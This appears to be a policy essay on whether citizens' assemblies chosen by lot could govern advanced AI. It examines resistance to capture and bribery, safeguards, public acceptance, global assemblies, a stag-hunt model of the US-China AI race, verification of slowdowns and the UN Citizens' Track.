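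If people rarely try to capture advisory assemblies, a clean record is weak evidence that a design can resist capture. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a design is vulnerable, and that somebody tries to capture one advisory assembly in ten. Suppose also that half the attempts against a vulnerable design succeed, and that every successful capture is discovered. Three clean assemblies would then raise the chance that the design is sound from 50% to only 54%, and ten would raise it to 63%. If somebody tried to capture every assembly, three clean ones would raise it to 89%.

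Suppose a binding assembly is about to vote 55 to 45 to delay a product for 60 days, and the product would earn $1 billion a month. Bribing six members to switch their votes would let the release go ahead. At $1 million each, the bribes would cost 0.3% of the revenue that the delay would postpone. Most companies wouldn't consider bribery, and lawful influence is the more likely danger, but nobody has tested an assembly against incentives that large.

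Three well-run advisory assemblies and a clean audit are therefore a reasonable condition for moving to binding decisions, but not enough. A convenor could make the test harder by telling members at the start that some will receive fake offers, having an independent auditor make them, and publishing how many members reported theirs. Members would then have a reason to report real offers too. Binding decisions could also start with matters of modest value, such as a public body's own use of AI, before extending to any that could stop a major release.

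The people who create advisory assemblies may not want them to lead to binding ones. Macq and Jacquet (2023) found in *Institutionalising participatory and deliberative procedures* that the politicians who set up East Belgium's permanent assembly wanted to strengthen the region's identity, save the electoral model of democracy and restore the legitimacy of traditional leaders. An advisory assembly can serve all of these aims indefinitely.

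### Safeguards

Each common safeguard makes some kinds of capture harder and leaves others open.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Checking whether a bribed member kept the bargain | Payments that depend on the overall result |
| Late selection, with names kept secret | Approaching members before they meet | Campaigns aimed at the whole public, from which the members come |
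| Short terms | Building relationships with members | Dependence on staff and the first briefing |
| Separate bodies for drafting and deciding | Controlling a decision through one group | Drafters who offer only options they like |
| Confirmation by referendum | Buying a result from a few people | Expensive campaigns and long delays |
| Judicial review | Enforcing decisions outside the remit or won by bribery | Lawful decisions based on a biased briefing |

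A reader commenting on Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) points out that the secret ballot has another gap, because lobbyists can reward members for what they say in public debates. Private debates would close this gap but make the reasoning harder for outsiders to follow, which strengthens Lafont's objection. Publishing a transcript without names is probably the best compromise.

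Rewards for reporting bribes could deter bribery more than secrecy would. If each of the six members in the earlier example independently had a 5% chance of reporting the offer, the chance of exposure would be 26%. If a generous reward raised each member's chance to 50%, the chance of exposure would be 98%. Rewards wouldn't work against an unspoken hope of a job, so members should also agree not to work for an AI developer for several years, and the state should compensate them fairly for this.

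Several designs separate drafting from deciding. Equality by Lot's *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) describes a plan in which elected legislators propose bills and large juries choose between them. Similarly, a regulator could draft three alternative rules for releasing AI models, and a jury drawn afterwards could pick one. The regulator would have an incentive to offer three versions of what it already wanted, so an earlier advisory assembly should write at least one of the options, and the jury should be able to reject them all.

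A referendum best answers Lafont's objection because it gives every voter the final say. It suits a general rule that will apply for years, but would be far too slow for a decision about a single release. Referendums are also subject to the voter ignorance that Guerrero describes. Oregon tries to reduce it through its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel chosen by lot studies a ballot proposal and gives voters an advisory opinion. Judicial review is worth having in any design, but developers have more money for litigation than most challengers, so a rule should stay in force while the courts consider it.

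Bagg proposes "citizen oversight juries", which would decide whether officials had favoured a private interest over a defined public one. They would not write policy. Service would be compulsory and last a few days or weeks. Each side would present its own case, as in court, so the jury would depend less on supposedly neutral staff. Anonymity and limits on media coverage, which already protect jurors in court, could protect these jurors too.

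Such a jury would fit advanced AI rather well. Suppose the 60-day waiting period for dangerous models becomes law, and a government testing body approves a release after 40 days. A challenger could argue that officials had bent the rule to help the company, and the jury would answer yes or no. It could block the release until the full period had passed, or send the case to a court. The jury wouldn't have to forecast what the model will do, and a different jury would hear the next case.

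Bagg's own main worry is that any additional body with a veto makes change harder. With AI, whether a jury would do so depends on which decisions it can review. A jury that can overturn only approvals will slow releases down, and one that can overturn only refusals will speed them up, so it should be able to review both.

This suggests an alternative to the usual plan, in which an assembly first advises on a rule and later writes a binding one. The assembly could keep advising on what the rules should say, with elected politicians responsible for adopting them, while separate juries make binding decisions on whether officials have applied them honestly. This would give people chosen by lot the final decision where they are hardest to capture, and leave the widest choices to politicians whom voters can remove. It would disappoint people who want citizens to write the rules themselves.

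### Whether the public would accept it

Even a well-protected decision would be fragile if most people thought the members had no right to make it. The most direct figures come from two 2020 surveys in France by Giraudet and colleagues. In both, more than 60% of respondents supported a permanent assembly with a veto over laws, but less than a third were confident that its members could deliberate productively. At least 35% in each survey supported the veto without having that confidence. Distrust of politicians is a likely explanation, though these figures alone can't prove it.

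In the February 2021 poll, 55% thought governments should automatically carry out an assembly's recommendations. This would remove parliament's final say, so it is a greater power than a veto, which leaves parliament to write the laws. Support may have been lower because people prefer parliament to have the final say, but the wording and date of the polls also differed. Neither question offered a referendum as an alternative.

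People may also support an assembly because they like its conclusions. In June 2020, 74% of the French public approved of the climate convention's main proposals, so much of the support for binding assemblies came from people who had reason to expect results they would like. *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 15 Western European countries, found that support depended partly on whether people expected to like the result. Support was highest among people with less education, a low sense of their own political competence and hostility towards elites.

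That makes general support a poor guide to what would happen after an unpopular decision on AI. Someone who backs a binding assembly because they distrust politicians may turn against it when it delays a product they use every day. Any sign of bias in the assembly's membership would make that more likely.

A government could test whether the public would accept an assembly's decisions before giving it any power. It could describe an assembly's decision on a dangerous AI model to a national sample, randomly varying whether the members delayed or allowed its release and whether the decision was advisory, binding, or binding only after a referendum. With about 400 people reading each of the six versions, or 2,400 in all, the survey would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between any two. The most useful answers would come from people who disliked the decision they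 read about, because a binding assembly needs their acceptance most.

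## Assemblies across borders and the problem of who would comply

Even if the public accepts a binding assembly's decisions, those decisions bind only people and companies subject to the law of the assembly's state. Most developers of advanced AI are in the United States or China, so an assembly in any other country would have little direct authority over them.

### What one country can control

Patel and Wilson (2025) argue in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that power over AI lies at the global level and that national regulation mostly responds to harm already done. Both work on a permanent global assembly, so they have an interest in that conclusion, and it goes a little too far. American and Chinese law cover nearly all the leading developers, so a binding assembly in either country could have a great deal of power, though one elsewhere would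 have less.

A country's main leverage over foreign developers is access to its market. Suppose Britain alone adopts the 60-day waiting period for dangerous models. An American developer could release its model at home on the first day and in Britain two months later, and an attacker abroad could use it against a British hospital in the meantime. Britain could instead allow a model onto its market only if British security teams had received it 60 days before its release anywhere. But if Britain accounted for 3% of a model's sales and the model stayed on the market for a year, delaying its release everywhere by two months could cost the developer over five times as much as leaving Britain.

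The European Union has a much larger market, so a developer would lose more by leaving. A few countries also control equipment that developers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Dutch assembly members might influence advanced AI more by advising on export licences than on model releases. None of these forms of leverage works well once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can download them from abroad.

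### Assemblies with members from many countries

The European Commission's citizens' panels are the most regular cross-border assemblies. Organisers contact people at random in all 27 member states and choose about 150, a third of them aged 16 to 25. Members can speak any of the EU's 24 official languages, so interpretation is a large part of the work. DemocracyNext's *Does Multilingualism in Citizens Assemblies Work* describes the seventh panel, on fairness between generations, which an observer attended in late 2025. Without headphones, the observer often had only a vague idea which language a member was speaking.

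These panels advise the European Commission, which can propose laws for 27 countries. In 2020 the Commission promised binding targets for reducing food waste, and it proposed them after a panel discussed the subject in 2022 and 2023. Because the promise came first, the panel can claim little credit for the decision to set targets.

The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to represent the whole world. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), its first lottery chose places using NASA data on population density, so that crowded places were more likely to be picked. Local organisations recruited people near each chosen place, and a second lottery picked the 100 members. They met online, with local hosts who interpreted for them and helped with the technology. Their question was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively.

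UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the project in October 2021, according to the Global Assembly's own report. The members produced a declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate conference. No government had promised to answer it, and its effect on the negotiations is hard to find. The organisers wanted to build citizen power independent of institutions, which probably helped the assembly's credibility but left no institution responsible for acting on the result.

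Its successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly, is meant to be permanent. Patel and Wilson say that Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu were among its backers at its launch in September 2024. None of the three is home to a leading AI developer. The organisers worked with the Brazilian government and at one stage hoped to hold the assembly before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. But its 105 members, chosen by lottery, first met on 17 January 2026, according to DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026), an opinion article by an organiser. They spent more than 40 hours learning about climate and food.

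Brazil still held the conference presidency, so it could receive the members' "Calls to Action". A supporter writing for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for democratic global institutions, cared less about whether every proposal survives than about the proof that ordinary people can handle the subject. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show whether a government would comply.

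The delay also pushed back the assembly's work on AI. In March 2025 Patel and Wilson expected this work to start in early 2026, but by January 2026 the organisers were planning it for later that year.

A policy paper described by Democracy International proposes a permanent home for global assemblies inside the United Nations. Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create subsidiary bodies, and different parts of the UN could then convene citizens' assemblies when they needed them. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so neither the United States nor China could block this alone, though neither would have to obey the result. David Levai of the Iswe Foundation, which helps to organise the Global Citizens' Assembly, said in a discussion reported by Democracy Without Borders that the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future had shown "no political will" for the idea.

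### Proposals for a global assembly on AI

Connected by Data's 2024 report, written with partners including Iswe, sets out five ways to hold a global public deliberation on AI:

- A panel could review the results of an AI summit, as the People's Panel on AI did in London in 2023.
- An independent global assembly could choose its own recommendations.
- Groups in many countries could hold separate discussions using shared materials.
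- Online tools could collect and sort contributions from very large numbers of people.
- Existing deliberative processes could add questions about AI.

The options differ mainly in how many people take part and how representative those people are. A summit review has the clearest audience, because officials have just announced something that members can criticise. An independent assembly would be harder for governments to steer, but they could also ignore it more easily. Patel and Wilson list the report's next steps as finding institutions to receive the results, paying for large-scale deliberation, building ways to learn from it, and working with social movements. These steps could make the advice better and more widely heard, but they don't give a developer a reason to follow it.

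Landemore has supported a global process since at least 2023, when she co-wrote *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* with Sorota and Tang. Her August 2026 essay proposes a three-tier plan. First, AI models would question huge numbers of people and draft a statement of what those people want AI to do and never do. Participants would then test and rewrite the draft in live online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

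The first tier would publish results by region, so that a global average didn't hide disagreements. Landemore gives the example of a Western emphasis on individual privacy and greater concern in Africa and India for development and control over national data. She acknowledges that users of AI products don't represent humanity and that the models may distort what users say. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey.

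Her remedy is to have several models draft and argue, and to record the positions they drop. This would expose some differences between companies, but it would miss any bias the models share. She also notes that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. That argument works only if the later tiers happen, and the companies running the consultation would have less reason to pay for them once they had a popular draft.

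Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly, so that companies don't own the result. Governments would provide official standing, money and a commitment to act, and the commitment is the hardest of these to get.

### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore's September essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, explains why two governments might keep a promise that nobody can enforce. They describe two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation at home, so ending that race would also weaken the case for letting the companies race.

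They compare both races to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them all for days, but only if everyone stays at their post. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. A hunter who trusts the others does best by staying, but one who expects somebody to leave should take the hare. The stag stands for AI developed slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare for the lead a country gets by continuing to race.

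The table gives invented payoffs for the two countries, with the American payoff first.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by slowing down and 3 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by slowing down and 2 by racing. The same holds for China, so slowing down together and racing together are both stable, though both countries would prefer to slow down together.

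Let *p* be the probability that Washington assigns to China slowing down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above two-thirds, so a government that thought cooperation only slightly more likely than not would still race.

An assembly could make restraint rational by raising each country's confidence that others would comply, or by helping to change the payoffs. Early detection of cheating could let a country that had slowed down alone catch up and lose less, and a penalty would make racing alone less attractive.

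| Change to the game | Confidence in the other side needed to slow down |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Early detection raises the payoff for slowing down alone from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| A penalty cuts the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2 | 50% |
| Both | 33% |

Landemore and Tang focus on confidence, which they think requires verification and a witness all parties believe. They propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves, but they could choose the evaluators, approve the standard for what counts as slowing down, question the evaluators about their findings and publish a verdict on whether each side had kept to the standard.

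All of this assumes that the race is a stag hunt. Suppose winning alone is worth 6 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% values racing alone at 3, as in the table. One that puts the risk at 10% values it at 5.4, more than the 4 it gets if both sides slow down, so it would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which a trusted witness can't solve.

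Each government's view of how dangerous AI is matters at least as much as its trust in the other. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a September 2026 discussion, describes a week in which Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down and President Trump "called the whole thing a conspiracy". An assembly might persuade a president that voters take the danger seriously, but an American assembly would be better placed to do that than a global one.

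### Whether Washington and Beijing would believe it

*A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, published in The Dossier, an opinion newsletter hostile to any slowdown, argues that nobody could verify a deal with China. It claims that satellites can't observe AI progress the way they measure gases and that China wouldn't admit inspectors, so in practice only the United States would slow down. The article offers little evidence, but many American politicians probably share this suspicion.

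Part of the objection is too strong, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. But a satellite can't show what the computers inside are doing, and researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all. If he is right, two honest governments could disagree about whether either had kept its promise.

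A witness's report of a slowdown is weak evidence unless the witness would have noticed cheating. Suppose that Washington starts with 50% confidence that Beijing has slowed down, and that the witness confirms a real slowdown 90% of the time. In the original game, a positive report would be enough for Washington to slow down only if the witness misses secret racing less than 45% of the time. If Washington starts with 20% confidence, that limit falls to about 11%.

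Those rates depend largely on the inspectors' access and skill, and choosing assembly members by lot improves neither. An assembly could add assurance that nobody had bribed the inspectors or rewritten their report. This would help if the dispute were about honesty, but not if Chinese companies kept the inspectors out. Landemore and Tang cite pledges of continuing access for evaluators, but these come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both American.

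The United States and the Soviet Union verified their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles without a neutral third party. Each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites. A similar arrangement for AI would probably reassure the United States and China more than a citizens' assembly would. Smaller countries, which would have no inspectors of their own, would have more use for the assembly's conclusions.

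An assembly could help more before the inspections begin. If two governments each suspect the other of proposing limits to suit itself, they might more easily accept a limit chosen by people from both countries and many others. Specialists would still have to express it in terms that inspectors could check.

### Members from authoritarian states

If members were chosen by lottery in proportion to population, an assembly of 105 would have about 18 from China, 19 from India and 4 from the United States. American politicians would find it hard to accept such an assembly's decisions about American companies. Equal numbers from China and the United States would better suit negotiations between them, but the assembly could no longer claim to represent the world's population proportionally.

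Choosing the Chinese members by a fair lottery would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. In 2005 officials in Zeguo, a Chinese township, let residents chosen by lot rank local building projects, and largely followed their priorities. But roads and sewage works are much safer to discuss than whether the state is secretly training an AI model. Organisers of a global assembly would need local partners, which the authorities could license, watch or replace. Even if the lottery were honest, members might fear punishment for criticising their government, especially since a local host who interpreted for them would hear everything they said.

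Leaving out authoritarian countries would solve this problem but defeat the assembly's purpose, since the Chinese government has no reason to believe an assembly that excludes its citizens. Secret ballots and independent interpreters would help. The organisers could also check whether any one country's members had decided the result. Suppose 84 of the 105 members (80%) support a limit, including all 18 from China. Without those 18, support is still 66 out of 87 (76%), so orders from Beijing can't explain the majority. If the vote were 55 to 50, the same 18 members could have decided it, and the organisers should treat the result as inconclusive.

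This check detects one government controlling its own citizens' votes. It doesn't detect pressure on members from several countries, or a witness whom all the members heard but none felt safe challenging. Americans may also face pressure, from employers or online abuse, though they have more freedom to report it.

### Reputation as a penalty

Landemore expects an AI constitution to gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Governments and campaigners would cite it, and states that ignored it would damage their reputations. She concedes that many states violate the declaration daily.

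The comparison with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is less encouraging given how long binding law took to follow. The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions, including the Soviet Union's. The two main treaties that turned its principles into legal duties came into force in 1976, 28 years later. Governments had also adopted the declaration themselves, so critics could hold them to their own words. Governments would need to endorse a text written by people chosen by lot before critics could hold them to it in the same way.

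Landemore also mentions more material penalties for a country that refuses to take part, which could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for computing power and chips. These penalties could work against a country that depends on others for both. They would be much weaker against the two countries whose behaviour matters most. American companies and the US government control a large part of the supply, and China is already building its own chips because of American export controls.

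In the payoff table, 50% confidence is enough only if a penalty takes away at least a third of the gain from racing alone. Embarrassment at the UN is unlikely to be that large a penalty for a government that expects AI to decide the balance of military power. Reputation might matter more to companies, which need to recruit researchers and keep customers. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. A limit from a respected assembly would give these employees something specific to demand from their employers.

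Advice with only reputational force is worth having, but not as the main safeguard in an agreement between rival governments. The governments would have to write a limit on AI into a treaty, with inspections and agreed consequences. An assembly could propose the limit and judge publicly whether the treaty met it.

### The Citizens' Track on AI

The most organised attempt to give the public a place in international AI governance, the "Citizens' Track", has more modest aims. It is meant to bring the results of public deliberation into global talks. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) records the March 2026 meeting that planned it. The track's immediate target was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva that July. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so a government would take on no legal duty even if it accepted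 everything said there.

The campaign sent its requests in May. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asked the organisers to:

- show the findings of existing public panels, and let members of panels meeting at the time question experts at the Dialogue by video
- identify questions for deliberation, and invite assemblies around the world to report to the 2027 Dialogue
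- include affected communities in any review of the commitments that governments make
- track how public contributions shaped the discussion, and tell participants what happened
- make room at later Dialogues for a transnational assembly on AI governance.

The request for tracking is the closest to a duty to respond, but it covers only a record of influence, and governments could leave recommendations unanswered. Davies argues that the UN could encourage much wider participation by showing that it will listen, and cites a 2025 project for the UK's education department. Teachers ran classroom discussions using a shared toolkit, more than 1,000 students contributed in six weeks, and the government changed its standards for generative AI in schools. Connected by Data took part in the project, so this isn't an independent assessment. The project also involved a ministry acting within its own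 powers, and the UN has no such powers over AI developers.

The campaign launched its white paper and a case book at an official side event in Geneva. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, the case book covers over 80 participatory processes on AI from the previous five years, with more than 200,000 participants. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a summary of the white paper, Davies calls on leaders to create "docking points", places in official talks where delegates hear and consider the results of public deliberation.

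Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists its recurring themes, including unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children, and "multistakeholder engagement". The last usually refers to companies, academics and organised civil society, so a government could fully support it without convening people chosen by lot.

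At the end of July, Connected by Data (2026) reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget. It was raising money, planning a small delivery unit and hoping for hundreds of community assemblies before the next Dialogue. By September, the Citizens' Track on AI had more than 30 supporting organisations and was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for the assemblies.

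Community assemblies are usually shorter and less formal than citizens' assemblies, and can recruit members without a lottery. Hundreds of them could reach people a single global panel would miss, including those who don't use AI but whose jobs or schools it affects. But they would also attract people who already care about the subject, so adding up their votes wouldn't show what the world's population thinks. Organisers could use them to find arguments and neglected problems, then ask a smaller assembly, chosen by lot, to weigh these.

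The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, and Switzerland will host an AI summit the same year, according to the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights and technology. As of late November 2026, the project record in Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* described a workshop on linking the track to both meetings, but mentioned no commitment from the organisers of either to respond to the assemblies' recommendations. The organisers could make that commitment with little effort. Before the assemblies meet, they could publish a single question, such as what evidence a country should be required to give that its developers have slowed down, and name the delegates who will reply publicly to the assemblies' answers.
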